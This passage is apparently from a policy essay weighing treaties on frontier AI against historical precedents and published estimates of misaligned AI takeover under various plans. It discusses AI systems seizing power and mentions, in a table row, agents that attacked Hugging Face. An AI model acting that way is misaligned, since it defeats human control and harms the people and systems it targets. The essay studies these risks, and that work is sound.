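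The treaty was only partly responsible for this. Consumers were already boycotting spray cans that contained CFCs in the 1970s, and *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits action by citizens and companies alongside the agreement. But spray cans were a relatively easy case, because manufacturers could use other propellants and shoppers could see what they were buying. Few people know which gas cools their refrigerator or went into their insulation. A boycott could hardly have removed nearly 100 gases from industries around the world, so the treaty probably deserves much of the credit for the later reductions.

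### Conditions that went with success

Five conditions help explain why the Montreal Protocol was much more successful than the Biological Weapons Convention, and why the NPT fell in between. Four cases are too few to prove that any one of these conditions is necessary.

Agreements are easier to negotiate and police when a technology has few producers. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the leading gene-splicing laboratories could send people to a single conference. The activity also has to be visible, because even a single producer can hide what it makes, as the Soviet government did with biological weapons. CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, and making material for a nuclear bomb usually takes large facilities, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory.

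Substitutes let people give up a technology and still get what they wanted from it. Industry developed other coolants, American allies relied on American nuclear weapons, and biologists at Asilomar planned safer bacteria so they could keep splicing genes. Substitutes and financial help also keep the cost of compliance modest. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), on a meeting of the Montreal Protocol's members, lists money, accessible alternatives and reliable monitoring among the requirements for further progress.

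Finally, the people who have to comply must believe that the harm is real. The Asilomar biologists themselves warned that their work could be dangerous, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Soviet leaders evidently thought it was more dangerous to go without biological weapons than to have them.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others:

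| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A handful of companies in the US and China train the strongest models, mostly on chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer | Good |
| Visible activity | Large data centres are easy to find, but new algorithms and unreleased models are not. OpenAI needed a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face | Mixed |
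| Available substitutes | People could keep using existing models, but nothing else would do the work of a much more capable one | Poor |
| Modest cost of compliance | Anthropic postponed a model by at least six weeks without visible harm to its share price. A halt of many years would cost far more | Good for a short delay, poor for a long halt |
| Shared belief in the harm | Many researchers and some chief executives are worried, but Trump opposes a slowdown | Mixed among developers, poor among governments |

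Opinion can change faster than the other conditions, perhaps after an accident. Substitutes are harder to find, because customers pay for the same general ability that makes a model dangerous.

### Where AI differs from all four

AI is commercially valuable at every stage of its development, whereas recombinant DNA had no practical application yet when biologists met at Asilomar, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975). Some of them already saw its commercial promise, and two of the pioneers had applied for a patent in 1974, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. But no company stood to lose billions in sales by waiting. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would succeed in disputes where economic self-interest is strong, and Homeland Security News Wire argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves,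 although scientific rivals may.

Grace, however, found that biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because the companies had more money for safety and strong reasons to comply. But the guidelines set rules for how companies did profitable work and did not stop them from doing it. Asilomar is therefore a more hopeful precedent for safety standards in AI than for limits on capability.

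AI also improves quickly. A limit on the computation that developers may use becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve, whereas a limit on tonnes of CFCs stays as strict because a tonne destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987. The Asilomar scientists expected to relax their precautions as they learned more, and they did, with each relaxation rewarding researchers for their patience. An AI agreement would probably have to become stricter as models became more capable, just as the profits from breaking it were growing.

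The most serious difference is that humanity may not recover from a first failure. The ozone layer was already thinning when governments acted, and it can still heal. Grace uses escaped bacteria to show why this matters. If safety rules halve the number of escapes, and each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the rules have halved the problem. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same rules may only postpone the end. With a constant and independent monthly risk,

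chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − monthly risk)ᵐ,

where *m* is the number of months. Suppose that a rule cuts the monthly risk from 10% to 5%. Over one year, the chance of at least one failure falls from 72% to 46%, which is a large improvement. Over five years, it falls only from 99.8% to 95%. These numbers are invented and far higher than any real estimate, but the pattern holds for lower risks over longer periods. A modest reduction in a continuing risk of extinction is valuable mainly if people use the time to find something better.

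### Do countries sign only what they already want?

A sceptic can accept every success described here and still deny that the agreements caused it. Consumers turned against CFCs before the Montreal Protocol, and the United States gave up biological weapons before the convention that banned them. Perhaps a treaty only records what countries have already decided to do. If so, history gives no reason to expect a treaty to change what governments do about AI.

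This kind of selection can make a useless treaty look effective. The table uses invented numbers for 100 countries, of which 80 have almost no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 want them. If the treaty does nothing, only the uninterested countries join. If it works, ten of the interested countries join too, and inspections halve those ten countries' chance of building a bomb.

| | Treaty that does nothing | Treaty that works |
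|---|---|---|
| Uninterested members | 80, each with a 1% chance of building a bomb | 80, each with a 1% chance |
| Interested members | None | 10, each with a 20% chance |
| Interested outsiders | 20, each with a 40% chance | 10, each with a 40% chance |
| Average chance among members | 1% | 3.1% |
| Average chance among outsiders | 40% | 40% |
| Expected number of countries that build a bomb | 8.8 | 6.8 |

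A treaty that stops two countries from getting nuclear weapons can still have members with a worse record than those of a treaty that stops none, if it recruited countries that were harder to restrain. Comparing members with outsiders therefore cannot show whether a treaty works. Sceptics are right to distrust such comparisons, but the comparisons can also hide a real effect.

Countries may want everyone to stop developing a dangerous technology but be unwilling to stop alone. In this situation, known as an assurance game, two sides may both want restraint for years and never get it because neither can be sure the other will hold back. CSIS describes a similar argument from the NPT's defenders, who say the treaty reduces countries' uncertainty about what others are doing and gives them more to lose by cheating. Countries would join such a treaty because they already wanted restraint, but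 they would still need the treaty to achieve it.

The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons with no intention of keeping it, which is a counterexample to the claim that governments only sign bans on weapons they don't want. Inspections matter because a signature is weak evidence of what a government wants. South Korea's experience suggests that pressure from an ally can persuade a reluctant country to accept them.

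What governments want can also change after they sign an agreement. In 1987, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out almost entirely and, in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, extended the treaty to gases that warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. The first agreement gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes, which made stricter limits cheaper and easier to accept. It is hard to explain these later commitments as a record of what countries already wanted in 1987.

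Neither the US nor China currently wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and in none of these cases did a treaty restrain two unwilling superpowers. The Montreal Protocol suggests that they could start with a weaker agreement and tighten it later. But governments took years to strengthen that treaty, while leading AI companies now release new flagship models every few months.

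## How much agreements could change the risk

How much an AI agreement would lower the risk of extinction depends on what it limits and how it might break down.

| Measure | Who has to comply | What it limits | Who checks | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises | The company that makes them | Training or release past a danger point that the company defines | Mostly the company itself | The company weakens the promise once it becomes expensive |
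| Pacing, as in Amodei's plan | Frontier developers in the United States | How soon a new model can help to build the next, and how far capability can run ahead of safety | Embedded evaluators and a government agency | The delay is too short, or foreign developers catch up |
| Safety standards | Developers in the markets that adopt them | Careless testing, security and monitoring, and sometimes release | Auditors and regulators | A dangerous model passes the tests |
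| Halt treaty | Every country that signs, and its developers | Computation for training, and some research | Inspectors from other countries | Someone trains in secret, algorithms improve, or a member leaves |

Choosing between these measures requires estimating how much each would lower the risk if it held and how likely it is to hold. Most published figures provide neither estimate.

### Headline estimates

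Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI could end humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times. The "one-in-five chance" in the article's headline is the top of his range.

Surveys give lower figures. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked different groups differently worded questions. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Either the two groups happened to differ, or mentioning control made the danger easier to imagine.

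In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The tournament counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

These estimates cover different periods, but a constant yearly risk can put them on one scale:

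yearly risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 / number of years).

| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | End of humanity | Within 30 years | 10–20% | 0.35–0.74% |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or a similar loss of power | No date | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Cannot be calculated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
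| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |

Hinton's upper figure is about 150 times the superforecasters' figure. Spreading the risk evenly over time is unrealistic, since most of it would presumably fall in the years around the arrival of superintelligence. But the choice of period can't explain a gap this large.

People often call such a figure someone's "p(doom)". Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that the term is informal shorthand and that the figures differ in what counts as doom and under what conditions. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has put the chance that things go horribly wrong at 70%, but that he did not mean the chance of extinction.

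### Estimates for particular plans

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has published the most detailed estimates that depend on policy. They accompany *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes it as a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

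Under Plan A, the two governments first pause all new training runs while they count the world's AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. Training then resumes slowly, with almost all AI research open to public view. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the governments stop increasing its capability until researchers have made much more progress on alignment.

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared Plan A with the alternatives, and Hamamoto, who works at a Japanese consultancy, reports Lifland's estimates. Lifland estimated the chances of avoiding a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. The table shows the chances of having one instead. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, had used the same letters in a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, to sort plans by the political will behind them.

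| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: companies race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | about 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation slows companies by at least two months | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
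| B: the US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| A: the US and China agree on a verified slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |

In these estimates, restraint by one leading company lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, domestic regulation lowers it by another 5, and a verified agreement with China lowers it by a further 27. Amodei's plan most resembles C+, so Lifland would presumably put the chance of takeover under it at more than 50%, far above the "very small" risk Amodei hopes for.

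Lifland assumed that someone attempts each plan from early 2029, so differences between the situations in which people would choose each plan don't distort his comparison. His figure for Plan A is a median over good and bad ways of carrying it out, so it already allows for some mistakes.

Lifland expects a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. With five thousand times as much work, his estimate of the risk falls by a little under two thirds, which suggests that he expects some of the problem to remain unsolved even after an enormous effort.

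Takeover is not extinction. An AI system that seized power might leave people alive, and people could also use AI to kill everyone without any takeover. So

extinction risk = takeover risk × share of takeovers that kill everyone + extinction risk without a takeover.

If half of all takeovers killed everyone (an invented share), the extinction risk from takeover would be 37.5% under Plan D and 14% under Plan A. The gap between the plans would be 23.5 points, compared with 47 points for takeover itself. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. Individual authors put the chance of takeover under that plan at 19% to 30%, so he seems to expect that some takeovers would not be total catastrophes.

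Estimates of the risk of AI takeover differ much more for a race than for the agreement. Under looser assumptions than Lifland's, Greenblatt put the chance of takeover in a race at 45% and Kokotajlo put it at 90%. Given the narrow range of estimates for Plan A, the agreement would lower the risk by 15 to 26 percentage points from Greenblatt's figure and by 60 to 71 from Kokotajlo's. People who think a race would probably go badly can therefore expect a larger reduction in risk from an agreement, even if they are no more confident that the agreement itself would work.

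### An uncertain agreement

An agreement that would cut the risk by 47 points is worth much less if governments will probably never adopt it. The arithmetic of headline risk applies again, with *q* as the chance that governments adopt an agreement and it holds:

risk = *q* × (risk if the agreement holds) + (1 − *q*) × (risk without it).

In an example with invented numbers, alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, a 50% chance of being moderately hard and a 20% chance of being very hard.

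| | Easy (30%) | Moderately hard (50%) | Very hard (20%) | Average extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1% | 30% | 90% | 33.3% |
| Pacing that holds | 1% | 10% | 85% | 22.3% |
| A halt that holds | 1% | 3% | 20% | 5.8% |

The first average, for example, is 0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 33.3%. If alignment is very hard, the risk under a halt is still 20% because the halt may end before anyone finds a solution.

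If both measures were certain to hold, a halt would be far better. Now suppose that pacing has a 40% chance of being adopted and holding, and a halt has a 5% chance:

- with pacing, 0.40 × 22.3% + 0.60 × 33.3% = 28.9%
- with a halt, 0.05 × 5.8% + 0.95 × 33.3% = 31.9%

Pacing now reduces expected risk more than the halt does, although it would prevent less than half as much risk if both held. The halt would need a 16% chance of holding to match pacing.

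Changing one input at a time shows which inputs affect the comparison most. In the table, raising the chance that alignment is very hard lowers the chance that it is moderately hard by the same amount.

| Change to the example | Chance of holding that a halt needs to match pacing |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Pacing has a 20% chance of holding instead of 40% | 8% |
| Pacing leaves a 20% risk instead of 10% when alignment is moderately hard | 9% |
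| Alignment has a 40% chance of being very hard instead of 20% | 9% |
| A halt leaves a 60% risk instead of 20% when alignment is very hard | 23% |

None of these changes is enough to make a halt with a 5% chance better than pacing. The halt would be better if pacing had less than a 12.5% chance of holding, or if alignment had more than a 57% chance of being very hard while its chance of being easy stayed at 30%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance that alignment is very hard is well above 57%, so they can consistently favour a halt while admitting that governments will probably refuse it. Amodei can also consistently favour pacing if he thinks alignment is probably moderately hard.

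Each percentage point added to the chance that a halt holds lowers the overall risk by 0.275 points, compared with 0.11 points for pacing. A campaigner who could raise the chance of a halt from 5% to 7% would therefore reduce the risk more than one who could raise the chance of pacing from 40% to 44%.

The two campaigns can also help each other. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Hamamoto reports that in August Kokotajlo's organisation suggested domestic options, including one that would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. That is a much longer wait than Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

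Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people who do alignment research with AIs to converge on wrong answers. But according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to a halt. If pacing led to a successful halt in a tenth of the cases where it held, the overall risk in the example would fall by about another 0.7 points.

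How long an agreement has to last also affects *q*. Suppose that governments have a 30% chance of adopting an agreement, and that it then has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. These numbers are invented too. Its chance of being adopted and surviving for *n* years is

0.30 × 0.95ⁿ,

which is 27% after two years, 18% after ten and 6% after thirty. A short agreement and a long one could be equally popular with governments and still have very different chances of doing their job.

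Alexander thinks the biggest danger for Plan A is going so slowly that the deal falls apart. He points out that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* rejects an indefinite halt for a similar reason. It is sympathetic to the idea and says a halt might even be better than Plan A, but it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade, with less progress on alignment than Plan A would have made by then.

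Governments' interest is hard to predict even over a few months. The authors gave Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening in the comparison that Hamamoto describes, while 80,000 Hours gives their range as 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate. On Lifland's figures, a 3% chance of moving from a race to Plan A would lower takeover risk by 1.4 percentage points, and a 20% chance would lower it by 9.4.

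### How an agreement could raise the risk

The formula treats an agreement that fails as if nobody had signed it. A failure could be worse than that if it lets a careless developer take the lead and the careful ones then rush to catch up. A more complete formula is

risk = *q* × (risk if it holds) + *f* × (risk if it fails) + (1 − *q* − *f*) × (risk if nobody adopts it),

where *f* is the chance that governments adopt the agreement and it fails. Suppose that pacing in the example has a 20% chance of failing in this way, in addition to its 40% chance of holding, and that a failure raises the risk to 45%. The overall risk is then 31.2%, so failures have cancelled more than half of the benefit. They would cancel all of it if they raised the risk to 55%.

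When a halt is much more likely to collapse than to hold, a smaller rise in risk after a collapse is enough to cancel its expected benefit. If a halt has a 5% chance of holding and a 10% chance of collapsing, attempting it has no expected benefit if a collapse raises the risk from 33% to 47%. The hardware overhang is therefore a more serious objection to an unpopular halt than to a popular one. Kokotajlo expects that developers who resumed a race after a failed agreement could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped.

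*AI 2040* proposes that China build its new data centres in Canada and the US build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily reach them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would lose the hardware it had added since signing, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped. The AI developer Kyle Corbitt can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it is an easy target. Zvi thinks that part is less difficult as long as the economics work out. *AI 2040* also suggests kill switches controlled by the rival country, which wouldn't need Canadian voters' approval.

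Enforcement could itself start a war. In the authors' Plan B scenario, cyberattacks on Chinese projects lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war. The authors think even a well-run Plan B would be significantly worse than Plan A or a halt. A nuclear war could kill billions but would probably leave survivors, so it might add little to extinction risk, and people who ranked policies by that risk alone would give it little weight.

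Rules that prevent an AI takeover may also give some people too much power. Under Plan B, the president would end up controlling a single project combining the leading companies' staff, chips and algorithms. Lifland estimates that if AI does not take over, the world has a 58% chance of a great future under Plan A (42/72), 50% under Plan B and 40% under Plan D. The remainder includes futures in which people keep control of AI but something else goes badly wrong, such as a dictatorship, so these estimates suggest how much this sort of danger matters to him.

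Plan A tries to limit this danger by making research public and letting companies in many countries reach the frontier. A secret project that broke the agreement could also use the published methods. Plan A still favors publication, arguing that outsiders are more likely to catch dangerous practices and hidden loyalties when they can see how developers train their models. It also expects a secret project to have too few chips to keep up.

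### What waiting costs

A delay that prevents extinction may also delay treatments that would have saved lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The fatal condition is ageing and disease, which he supposes superintelligence could largely cure.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they might live about 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as

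(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any chance of extinction below about 97%.

Critics object that this seems to justify a gamble in which everyone almost certainly dies. Bostrom replies that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, and omits much else that affects whether the gamble is acceptable. His later models allow for progress in safety, the quality of people's lives and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as people get more of them. In these models, it is still often better to accept a high risk. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the optimal delay further, presumably because people who are ill or old now have little time left.

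Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

One weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients normally agree to an operation. A company that built superintelligence would be making that choice for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Most people who want a delay would allow superintelligence once it was safe, rather than ban it forever, so the harm from waiting is the deaths that occur before then.

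Carlsmith's figure for ordinary deaths, about 0.75% of people a year, makes that cost easy to add to the worked example. If superintelligence ended those deaths as soon as it arrived safely, a person alive today would have a chance of

*d* + (1 − *d*) × extinction risk

of dying either during the wait or in the catastrophe, where *d* is 0.75% times the number of years of delay. Suppose that pacing delays superintelligence by two years and a halt delays it by twenty, and that both are certain to hold.

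| | Years of delay | Extinction risk | Chance that a person alive today dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Pacing | 2 | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Halt | 20 | 5.8% | 19.9% |

The halt still does best, but by a much smaller margin than before. If it had to last more than about 25 years, pacing would be better for people alive today. If it had to last more than about 39 years, it would be worse for them than no agreement. Their death rate would rise as they aged, so the real limits would be somewhat shorter.

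This calculation gives no weight to people not yet born. Extinction, unlike a delay, would prevent all future generations from existing, so people who care about those generations have a much stronger reason to wait. Bostrom had planned to study timing from that point of view too, but he says at the start of his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post that he set it aside because the paper was already long. He adds that it would matter to an overall judgement.

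Someone who thinks alignment is almost certainly easy may reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the chances of easy, moderately hard and very hard alignment are 95%, 4% and 1%. Pacing would then cut the extinction risk only from about 3.1% to 2.2%, while 1.5% of people would die during a two-year delay. On those figures, pacing would do people alive today more harm than good. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds *AI 2040* implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. But someone who doubts that superintelligence could kill everyone should probably also doubt that it could quickly abolish death, and so should expect a delay to do less harm.

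An agreement would not delay every benefit of AI. People could keep using existing models during most proposed halts, and Kokotajlo thinks that over the next 20 years, even today's AI, without further advances, would change the world about as much as the internet did. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, during an AI slowdown. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, seriously doubts that such growth is realistic. If he is right, Plan A would bring voters and governments much smaller benefits during the slowdown, and fewer of them might keep supporting it.

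### Why none of these numbers is a measurement

Nobody can estimate how much a treaty would change the risk of extinction from superintelligence the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, because there are no past cases to count. The published figures summarize their authors' beliefs, some more carefully than others, and even the careful ones vary with how the question is asked.

*AI 2040* gives two sets of estimates of the chance of AI takeover, one in its main scenario and one in a comparison of plans. For Plan C, a short pause by one company, Lifland's estimate was 60% in the comparison but about 50% in the scenario. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan C was about 20% in the scenario, while none of the authors went below 19% in the comparison for Plan A, a treaty with China. If the two sets were comparable, Greenblatt would see almost no benefit in the treaty over the pause. He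 has called Plan A the best plan anyone has written up, so it is much more likely that the two sets rest on different assumptions.

The 42% in Lifland's comparison is the estimated chance of a great future if someone attempts Plan A. Hamamoto first reported it as the plan's chance of success, then corrected the description. Multiplying the 42% by the 3% to 15% chance of adoption gives about a 1% to 6% chance that governments adopt Plan A and a great future follows.

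Agreement between published estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters borrow from one another. Lifland's estimate of a 75% chance of takeover under Plan D matches the starting risk in Gan's model of delay, but Gan took his figure from the AI Futures Project, so the match adds no evidence. *AI 2040* also has six authors who worked on the same scenario for a year and will have heard most of one another's arguments.

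Some of them have good records as forecasters. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest on predicting AI progress, and in August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as its scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted. These records are a reason to take their views on the speed of AI seriously. They give less reason to trust their views on takeover, because someone can predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about what a superintelligence would want.

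Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. This is reasonable because an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change their order. If alignment is easier than he thinks, for instance, all his risk estimates are too high, but Plan A's risk may still be the lowest. Other errors would affect the plans unequally. Plan A could lose its advantage over a domestic slowdown if a deal with China is much more likely to collapse than he assumes, or if publishing research helps secret projects more than it helps safety.
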